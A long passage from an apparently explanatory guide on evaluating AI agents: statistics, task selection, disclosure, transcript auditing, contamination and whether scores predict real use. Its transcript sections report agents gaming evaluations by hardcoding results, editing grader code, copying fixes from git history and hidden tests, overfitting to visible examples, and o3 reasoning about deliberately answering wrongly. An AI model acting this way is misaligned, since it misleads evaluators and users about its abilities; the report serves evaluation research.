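All three benchmarks consist of questions, so the study didn't test the method on agents. Agent suites are usually smaller, and an agent may always pass some tasks and always fail others, a pattern that a bell curve of difficulties may not fit well. Evaluators can check whether the curve fits their own results. Until someone has done so for a range of agent benchmarks, it is safer to average the trials for each task and calculate the standard error from those averages.

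### Running fewer tasks

Adding tasks and trials costs money. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, March 2026) reports that one run of an agent on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163, and that the most expensive run on GAIA cost $2,829. It examines whether evaluators could run fewer tasks and still rank agents correctly.

Its method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved, because very easy and very hard tasks barely distinguish agents. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks but largely preserved the rankings. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shrank from 89 tasks to 39, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was at least 0.97. Random subsets sometimes did nearly as well, but the worst of them had correlations just above 0.5.

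Predictions of the agents' full scores were much less accurate, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. A reduced set can therefore show which agent is better without showing how good it is. The method also fails in some situations:

- Few tasks may be of medium difficulty. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, only 4 of 65 tasks qualified.
- A new benchmark has no earlier results. Evaluators must first run five to ten agents on every task, and about 15 for stable results.
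- Agents may suddenly improve so much that tasks of medium difficulty become easy, and evaluators then have to choose again.

A high correlation across dozens of agents doesn't rule out mistakes in comparing agents with similar scores. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used a stricter test in which a partial run had to lead to the same conclusions about pairs of agents as the full benchmark, cover the required groups of tasks and leave few comparisons undecided. To pass, AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps, needed 15% of its tasks, tau-bench 25% and SWE-bench Verified 90%. SWE-bench Lite did not pass even with 95%.

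The shop could use a reduced set of tasks to compare early versions of its agent and run the full suite before a release. It shouldn't apply Ndzomga's filter to its regression tests, because the filter would drop the task that checks a customer's identity if nearly every version passed it, even though a failure there would be serious.

### Combining several qualities into one score

The rule for combining checks can matter more than any standard error. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, rescored existing trials from three benchmarks that apply several checks to a task:

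| Benchmark | Passed every check | Average share of checks passed | Passed at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

The agents' order hardly changed between the first two rules, with correlations of at least 0.975. But the comparison covered only 5, 18 and 7 agents on the three benchmarks, so it can't show that the choice of rule never affects a ranking.

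Combining different qualities into one score is riskier, because an agent may be strong in one and weak in another. Suppose agent A scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for tone, and agent B scores 80 and 95. With equal weights, B wins by 87.5 to 75. A wins only if accuracy counts for more than about 78% of the total. If the shop's managers can't agree on exact weights but all put accuracy at 90% or more, they can still choose A.

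Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence on the ranking, either. If every agent scores between 88 and 92 for tone but between 40 and 90 for accuracy, tone will hardly affect the ranking. The shop should publish the separate scores beside any total. To get the total's standard error, it should first calculate a total for each task and then work from those totals, because the qualities are scored on the same trials and may rise and fall together.

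An average over different kinds of work can hide as much variation as an average over different qualities. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model's performance on five kinds of business task before and after further training. Its success rate rose by 3.9 points in retail and 14.5 points in banking support. Within banking support, it improved on 69 tasks and got worse on 28.

### What to report with the score

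A score is hard to interpret without the details of the test. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports whose scores for apparently the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which one to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and one of the scaffolds had since changed.

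An audit published in May 2026 covered 12 well-known benchmark papers, eight on agents and four on older tests without agents. An auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it disclosed each of five things: the exact benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38, and the other four averaged 0.66 with the scaffold category left out because it didn't apply to them. None of the agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the agents, and none fully identified the test environment.

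A single auditor scored everything in one pass, and some decisions were close. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the audit a pilot and say a second auditor could reasonably change several scores. They suggest that the scaffold category pulled down the agent papers' average, but these papers averaged 0.44 on it, so leaving it out would lower their overall score to 0.36. The audit covered the papers that introduced the benchmarks, some years old, so it can't show how much companies disclose when they report results today.

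The audit's categories, together with the statistics above, give a practical list for anyone who publishes an agent's score:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version, number of tasks and how the evaluators chose any subset | Repairs and omissions change the score |
| Scaffold version, prompt, tools, and limits on time and steps | The score belongs to the model and scaffold together |
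| Exact test environment | A container's name can later point to different contents, while a digest, a code calculated from the contents, can't |
| Model, settings and date of the test | A provider can change the model behind a name |
| Trials per task, and how the evaluators combined them | One attempt and the best of ten are different achievements |
| Standard error, and whether it covers this benchmark or similar tasks | Readers need it to judge whether a difference could be chance |
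| Tokens, time and money | Two agents with equal scores may differ greatly in cost |
| Number of failures of each type | Timeouts and wrong answers need different fixes |

In the benchmark runs that Ndzomga collected, the cost per SWE-bench task ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and scaffold. A shop that handles thousands of refunds a day might reasonably give up a few points of accuracy for savings that large.

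Ndzomga also asks benchmark operators to publish a plain file with one row for each agent and task. A reader could use such a file to calculate the 3.9-point paired standard error for the shop's agent and its rival. The published scores of 70% and 62% are only enough to calculate the 6.7-point unpaired standard error.

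## Checking transcripts for shortcuts and broken tests

Evaluators have to read transcripts to find out why trials passed or failed, because a standard error only shows how far a score might move by chance. Suppose someone left notes such as "lamp arrived broken" in the shop's test database. The agent could pass the broken-order task by reading the note instead of asking the customer. It could also fail another task because the refund tool timed out. Running more trials would make the score more precise but wouldn't fix either problem.

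### Reading passes as well as failures

Someone who reads only the failures will find only the faults that lower the score, such as broken tools and overly strict graders. Leaked answers and lucky guesses are among the passes. In this invented audit, the shop reads all 30 failures from its 100 trials and a random half of the 70 passes:

| What decided the result | Failures (30 read) | Passes (35 read) |
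|---|---|---|
| The agent's own work | 19 | 30 |
| A timeout in the refund tool | 6 | 0 |
| A grader that rejected a correct refund | 5 | 0 |
| A leftover note that gave away the answer | 0 | 5 |

If the same proportion holds across all 70 passes, about 60 were sound and 10 came from a note. The grader also rejected five correct refunds, so the agent did the work properly in about 65 trials. It failed through its own mistakes in 19. The other 16 trials, which had a note or a timeout, don't show whether the agent could have done the work itself, so its success rate on these tasks could be anywhere from about 65% to 81%.

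The shop should delete the notes, repair the tool and the grader, and rerun every task for every agent it wants to compare. Correcting the existing marks isn't enough. If the shop reran only the failures, some would pass by luck, while none of the earlier passes would be retested.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, set out four principles for this work:

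- Decide what the analysis is for. A handful of confirmed cases is enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, but a claim about how often a behaviour leads to failure needs accurate labels on every transcript.
- Make sure the record includes everything the agent saw. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke the rules without its full instructions.
- Write a rubric for the behaviour, and check the resulting labels against human judgement on transcripts that played no part in writing it.
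- Count how often the behaviour occurs in passes and in failures. If agents take shortcuts only in trials that they fail anyway, the shortcuts haven't inflated the score.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts with the purpose. In its worked example, on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, the purpose is to check that the evaluation itself worked.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

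For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. They then used Docent, a tool that searches transcripts with a language model, on 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

AssistantBench has agents look up information on the web. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's own answers online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. On CORE-Bench and the programming benchmark SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the tests.

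Other faults lowered scores. AssistantBench required agents to return a blank if they couldn't find the answer, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file.

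Eight leaked answers are too few to change the leaderboard much. The obstacles may matter more, but the 40% figure doesn't show that they caused the failures. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, nearly every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded. These data also make it hard to tell a bad scaffold from a bad benchmark, because 11 of the 13 scaffolds ran on only one benchmark (*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, 2026).

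### Finding faulty tasks from transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on the airline tasks in τ-bench. They looked for tasks that 13 agents almost never passed, and for tasks where stronger agents did relatively worse than weaker ones. An LLM judge then read each transcript and the answer key, without knowing the verdict, and decided whether the agent should have passed. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand.

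They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, one more than the Princeton leaderboard lists. Removing these tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so their average on the faulty tasks must have been only 1.6%.

Removing tasks that nearly all agents fail would raise the average score even if the tasks were fair, so this result depends on the manual check. The check is more credible because Cuadron and colleagues had already found many of the same faults, and Kirgis's team learned this only after finishing its analysis.

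Transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal.

### How well automated scanners work

A single trial can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than a person can read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested whether language models can search for flaws instead. They wrote instructions for four scanners, each of which looks for one kind of flaw, and ran them with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human reviewers graded 742 of the transcripts in the final test. The table gives the scanners' catch rates and false alarm rates:

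| Flaw | GPT-5.4: detected | GPT-5.4: false alarms | Sonnet 4.6: detected | Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had access to the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Agent could pass by guessing | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Broken tool or environment | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

When a flaw is rare, even a modest false alarm rate makes most flags wrong. Only 16% of GPT-5.4's flags for broken tools were correct. The catch rates are also uncertain. Reviewers confirmed only ten cases of broken tools, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's 74% catch rate runs from 42% to 100%. The reviewers could see the scanners' output as they graded, so the figures may overstate how well they agree with the scanners.

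Many of the scanners' mistakes came from missing context. Scanners flagged CORE-Bench for not having software packages installed, although installing them is part of the task. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged the simulated customer's messages in τ²-bench as leaked information.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts someone must read to rule out a common flaw. If 5% of transcripts have the flaw, and a reader detects a share d of such cases, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is:

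(1 − 0.05d)^n

For a person who detects 80% of cases, this falls to about 5% at 75 transcripts. For a scanner that detects half, reaching 5% takes about 120 transcripts. The formula assumes the transcripts are independent, so 75 trials of one task wouldn't be enough. It also ignores false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 10%, a scanner would flag about 12 of 120 sound transcripts, and a person would have to check every flag.

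Kirgis and colleagues argue that one unreliable model can still usefully check another, because recognising a particular behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. They also argue that reading a few transcripts closely teaches evaluators more than extra runs would. The scanner results support using models to find suspicious transcripts, but a person still has to decide which suspicions are right.

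### Answers from training or from the internet

*Contamination* means that a model saw test questions or answers in its training data. The risk is high for SWE-bench Verified because its tasks come from public software projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI tried to measure contamination by giving GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini recited the task's description and the programmers' fix.

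Reciting a fix proves that the model had seen it, but doesn't show how much that raised its score. Better evidence of the effect on scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django, the software it was repairing.

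Contamination is especially misleading when the tests are also faulty, because a model that remembers the original code can supply details that an equally skilled programmer couldn't guess. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examines this kind of fault in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 graded programming milestones. In 25 of them, a test depended on a name or file location that the agent couldn't infer. Parts of the software with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of agents, but the tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original names.

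Agents can also find the answer during the trial. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task whose container held the finished repair and the hidden tests. The agent ran the hidden tests, compared its files with the finished versions and submitted an identical repair. Mohl and colleagues found a similar case on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied a fix from the git history, including the programmer's explanatory comment, which it is very unlikely to have written independently.

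Evaluators can block the git history and restrict internet access, as Cursor did, and they can run the hidden tests in a separate environment. These measures don't remove what a model learned in training, so evaluators also need new tasks.

Using information remembered from training isn't always clearly cheating. In a CVE-Bench trial, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a web application with a secret key that it apparently knew from training. The key was publicly available, so a real attacker might know it too, and the reviewers couldn't decide whether using it was a violation.

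### Solutions fitted to the visible examples

Even when the answers are secret, an agent can fit its work to the examples it has seen. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other agents. For each building task, the coding agent could practise on two example cases. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six new cases. Of 50 attempts, 11 ended practice with a score of at least 90, but those 11 averaged 9.9 on the new cases.

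The worst overfitting was easy to see in the code. According to Radar Digital, Qwen3.6 wrote a 2,073-line database agent that recognised phrases from the two examples and ran queries prepared for them. The agent scored 96 at the end of practice, then failed all six new cases.

The drop from 90 to 9.9 reflects more than overfitting, because the examples covered only a small part of the written requirements and the new cases tested the rest. An agent that ignored half of the requirements would show the same pattern without overfitting to the examples. The five improvement tasks allow a fairer comparison because their practice and test cases came from the same pool. On those tasks, the agents gained 13.1 points on the practice cases but only 1.8 on the test cases.

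Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. The researchers kept the version with the best practice score, and the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. But they also read the code and transcripts and found solutions fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 improvement runs, which the scores alone could not have shown.

More examples didn't reliably help the agents. On two of the building tasks, going from no examples to two raised the average score by about 30 points. Going from two to four made no difference on one task and lowered the average from 33.5 to 15.2 on the other, though each average comes from only three attempts.

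The shop's developers can also overfit to the test tasks. If they rewrite the agent's prompt after every failure on the same 100 tasks, the score will rise faster than the agent improves. They should set aside some tasks, use them only before a release, and replace them after using the results to change the agent.

### Exploited graders

Evaluators can write a cheating script to expose the loopholes they think of, and read transcripts to see which ones agents find on their own. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents changed the evaluation's code so that it reported success no matter how badly they did.

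Failed attempts can also reveal shortcuts. A task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires a program that outputs a digit from 0 to 9. Mohl and colleagues found an agent that tried to submit a script that always printed the same digit, which had a one-in-ten chance of passing. The attempt failed, so the shortcut didn't show up in the score, but another agent could pass the same way.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that not every success should count, because a test is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, where a shortcut may not exist. Others argue that any success counts, since finding an unexpected route is a skill. It helps to check whether the shortcut would be available in real work. An agent that rewrites its grader, for example, has done nothing a client could use. The case is less clear in a CORE-Bench task that required the agent to run three programs and report the labels on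 the resulting graph. GPT-5.4 read the labels in the plotting code and never ran the programs. A real client's code would also contain the labels, so this might be a sensible way to find them, but it doesn't show that the agent can reproduce a study.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with real customers. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer incorrectly. They also list a case in which o3 considered underperforming but answered honestly, so its score for that trial would be the same as if it had never considered it.

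Recognizing a test can also raise an agent's score. While working on the Django task, GPT-5.2 wrote that "hidden tests will check new behavior". In August 2026, METR found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to learn how the evaluation scored them.

These cases don't show how often a model's result changes because it recognizes that it is being tested. Searching transcripts for words like "test" misses the times a model doesn't write that thought down, and it also returns many innocent mentions, because coding agents have many other reasons to mention tests.

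The shop could get better evidence by running each request twice, once from a customer called "Test User 1" and once from a customer with a realistic name and order history. If the agent checks identity more often for "Test User 1", its test scores probably overstate how careful it is with real customers. If there is no difference, the shop has ruled out only the effect of those clues.

### When nearly every model passes

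A benchmark is *saturated* when several models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

Broken tasks can put the practical maximum well below 100%. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve, after the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. Those 82 make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Models can exceed this limit because they sometimes pass faulty tasks from memory, but a higher score would then partly reflect contamination.

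OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, it withdrew that recommendation after its audit found faults in SWE-bench Pro too. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis's coding index now averages three other benchmarks: DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA.

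The usual remedy is a harder test. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, gave *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) larger tasks and stricter grading than the previous version. Six models scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the old version and between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new one, so the gap between best and worst grew from 7.6 points to 21.6. On *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents look for bugs by using a program, the best of 15 agents passes 59.0% of tasks and nine pass fewer than half.

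Evaluators may also be able to learn more from tasks that models already solve. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether the way a model solves easy tasks can predict how it will do on hard ones. The researchers treated a task as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved it. An LLM judge then compared pairs of correct transcripts from older and newer models, and the researchers used these comparisons to estimate the newer models' ability on the remaining tasks.

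Across 16 models, this cut the average squared error by a factor of 5.3, compared with assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one. That makes the typical error about 2.3 times smaller. But the method was unreliable when new models worked differently from older ones. It underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, and in mathematics and science it did no better than the simple assumption in four of ten periods. In three of the four fields, errors also rose three- to fourfold when the judge wasn't given the models' reasoning, which many companies don't release in full. Evaluators still need a harder test, but the method may help until they have one.

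### Private and open test sets

OpenAI concluded from its audit that the field needs more privately written tests, because models can't memorise tasks that nobody has published. Specific Labs licenses the code in its *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) from companies, and none of it is on the public internet. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8% of its trials.

Private tasks are expensive, so benchmarks often have few of them. Real-SWE has ten, and every agent attempted each one eight times. If all 80 trials were independent, the standard error of the top score would be about 5 points. If the agent always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the standard error would be about 15 points.

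Keeping a test's tasks secret also keeps out people who might find mistakes in them. OpenAI found faults in SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, and so did a commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, who audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. Even a public test needs someone who will fix the faults people find.

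Contamination is hard to undo, but evaluators can let outsiders inspect a private test. This favours keeping the tasks used for important decisions private, provided that someone independent audits them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access to transcripts, with sensitive details removed. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Operators of a private test could publish most of this without revealing the tasks.

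Evaluators can also publish some tasks and keep others secret, as Artificial Analysis did with its knowledge test. They should divide the tasks at random so that scores on the two sets are comparable. The shop loses nothing by keeping its own suite private, but it should ask support staff who didn't write the tasks to check them and read some of the transcripts.

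## Whether test scores predict performance in use

Even with sound tasks, accurate graders and a stated margin of error, the shop may not know how its agent will do with next month's customers. The suite's scores can help only if they have predictive validity, meaning that they predict a later result that matters. That result could be whether a complaint stays resolved for a month, whether a customer is satisfied or, for a software team, whether the project accepts a code change.

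A test suite can correctly show which of two agent versions is better and still overstate how well both perform in use. For example, the versions might score 70% and 80% on the suite, while only 55% and 62% of their live cases stay resolved.

### Matching scores with later results

To test whether scores predict performance in use, evaluators need a score and a later result for the same piece of work or the same agent.

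The shop could run its graders on 1,000 live conversations and then wait 30 days to see which customers write in again. Suppose that 90% of the cases the graders passed stay resolved, compared with 50% of the cases they failed. The graders' verdicts would then help predict whether a case stays resolved. But this check doesn't use the suite's tasks, which could still be quite unlike the requests that customers send.

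The shop could test the tasks and graders together by comparing each agent version's suite score with the share of its live cases that stay resolved. But each version supplies only one data point. With five versions, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.99. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, so even scores on an unrelated test, such as spelling, would probably correlate with resolved complaints.

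Selection can also hide a real connection between test scores and live performance. The shop never releases versions that score badly, and those it releases have similar scores, so a useful test may appear to predict nothing. Comparing kinds of request within each version provides more data. If the agent scores 95% on refunds and 40% on suspected fraud in the suite, its live results should show a similar difference if the test predicts performance.

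### Code that passes its tests but fails review

The best evidence comes from programming, where maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches that five AI models wrote for 95 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted about 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24.2 percentage points below their automatic test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests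 would not have been merged.

Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

The standard error understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap. METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which comes from only 47 patches and could plausibly be between 54% and 80%. Across that range, the model with 34% acceptance would have an adjusted score between about 43% and 63%. The patches are also not independent, because several models attempted the same tasks.

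The comparison with people is also unequal, because the human patches had already been through review, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the review easier to pass than a real one.

Test scores also seemed to rise faster than acceptance, by 9.6 points a year, but this depends heavily on which models are in the sample. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In the forum discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?*, one participant concluded from the merge rates that models had not improved at programming for over a year, which is a stronger conclusion than five models can support. Another attributed part of the pattern to METR's choice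 of models. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so the study can't establish how large the gap is for current agents.

In an earlier and much smaller study, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large software projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. The submissions often lacked tests and documentation of their own whether or not the code worked, so a passing result gave little information about whether a submission included them.

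A rejected change can still be useful. METR estimated that the four submissions that passed the tests would take 26 minutes on average to repair, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task. These estimates are rough and cover only a handful of cases, but they suggest that evaluators should record how much work remains, because a missing comment can lower the merge rate as much as a useless program does.

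Whether a submission is accepted also depends on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to fix slow software and found that projects accepted 57% of them. About a fifth of the fixes went to projects that accepted less than 40% of agents' other submissions, and another fifth went to projects that accepted more than 90%. An agent's acceptance rate could therefore change a great deal if different projects started using it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) accounts for this by comparing submissions from agents and people within the same projects.

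Another response is to build the maintainers' standards into the test, as Cognition did in FrontierCode, the predecessor of FrontierCode 2.0. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest tasks. Cognition found that FrontierCode passed wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro. Its grading is therefore stricter, but measuring how well its scores predict merge decisions would still require comparing them with later decisions.

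### How companies check agents after release

Many teams have no test score to compare with their agents' performance in use. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilot projects. Fifteen of the teams had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. In a separate survey, 74% of respondents with deployed agents had people check the agents' work, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules.

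Only 31 people answered that survey question, and many participants came through the researchers' professional networks. The data are from April to November 2025, so the percentages may have changed. *AlphaEval* (2026) found a similar lack of formal testing in a survey of 27 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 63% had low confidence that they could tell whether a model update improved their product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging it.

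### Monitoring, A/B tests, feedback and review

Monitoring is the cheapest way to see what customers ask for, including requests nobody thought to include in the test suite. The shop can track refunds, tool errors, costs and conversations handed to staff. If refunds double overnight, monitoring will show it within hours, but someone still has to find out whether the agent has started approving refunds too readily or a courier has damaged a shipment of lamps.

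An A/B test can show that a new version caused a change, because it assigns customers to versions at random. Each customer should keep the same version for the whole test, or someone who writes twice may deal with both. Small improvements take a long time to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of cases resolved from 80% to 82%, the shop needs about 6,000 customers per version, which takes two months at 200 customers a day. The shop also needs to choose its measure carefully, because an agent that refunded everyone would score very well on customer satisfaction.

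User feedback often reveals problems that developers didn't expect, but it is a poor estimate of how common they are. Anthropic warns that such feedback is skewed towards severe problems. Suppose a shop's AI agent resolves 800 of 1,000 customer cases, and that 2% of the customers it helped leave a good rating, while 10% of the others leave a bad one. The shop gets 16 good ratings and 20 bad ones, so only 44% of the ratings are good, although the agent resolved 80% of the cases.

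Human review can provide a better estimate if the shop samples cases at random. Some teams in the study by Pan and colleagues send cases to experts when an LLM judge has low confidence, and also check a random share of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 100 of the shop's 1,000 conversations, and staff find that 60 of those are bad. They also read 90 of the other 900, chosen at random, and find three more. Since they read one in ten of the unflagged conversations, those three stand for about 30. The estimate is then about 9% of all conversations, compared with 6% from the flagged ones alone. However, reviewers see only the transcript, so they can't tell whether the lamp was really broken.

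### OpenAI's figures for research tasks

In its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at work that its own researchers give them. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

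These are real tasks whose results someone wanted, which is an advantage over benchmarks, but nobody wrote success criteria for them beforehand. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company judged success. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure if it found evidence of how the task had ended, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so the details may have changed.

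Leaving out uncertain cases can change the measured success rate a lot, as with an LLM judge's "Unknown" verdicts. If the classifier labels 23 of 100 tasks as successes, 27 as failures and the other 50 as uncertain, the reported rate is 46%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. Easy tasks may be overrepresented among the 50 labeled as successes or failures if they leave clearer evidence, such as a program that runs.

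Success rates depend just as much on which tasks researchers delegate. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. At those rates, a researcher who delegated one monitoring task for every four coding tasks would see 36% succeed. Delegating equal numbers of each would raise that to 52% without any improvement in the agent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Weighting October's results by March's mix of tasks would remove part of this effect, but researchers may also have learned which tasks of each kind an agent can handle.

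The rise from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's researchers get more finished work from agents, but weaker evidence of how much the agents improved. It also doesn't show whether benchmark scores predict performance in use, because the results aren't compared with benchmark scores. One such comparison would be to check whether scores on a benchmark of research work show the same large difference between monitoring runs and writing serving code.

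Figures from different companies are hard to compare because each company counts something different. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

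### Why results in use differ from test scores

Real users differ from simulated ones and rarely give an agent everything it needs. In software projects, much of the missing context consists of unwritten conventions that regular contributors know. An agent can fix a bug and still have its work rejected for ignoring these conventions.

People also give an agent longer tasks as they get used to it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among individual users of OpenAI's Codex, the share who gave it at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during 2026. A test suite based on last year's requests would contain too few of these long tasks, on which agents tend to do worse.

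Agents can do better in use than on tests because people correct them. Most benchmarks leave the agent to work alone, but 68% of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 1,819 scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ChatGPT, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. Some follow-ups only asked for clarification, so not all of them indicate mistakes.

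People may check an agent's work less carefully as they come to trust it. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a wrong refund in 5% of cases, and staff who check carefully catch 80% of these errors. Customers then get a wrong refund in 1% of cases. A better agent makes errors in only 3% of cases, but staff have begun to skim its work and catch only 30% of them. The rate of wrong refunds rises to 2.1%, even though the agent's test score has improved.

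Reliance on agents also makes their benefits harder to measure. In 2025, METR found that experienced programmers were 19% slower when they used AI tools, although they believed they were faster. METR started a new experiment to see how this had changed, but many developers wouldn't work without AI (Bowley, *METR's developer productivity research*, 2026), which left METR without a sound control group. METR thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much (quoted in Birchtree, *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

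### Why controlled tests are still necessary

A company might prefer to skip the test suite and monitor how its agent performs for customers, since results in use are what people care about. Test suites also take work to keep up to date, and a poor one can give false confidence.

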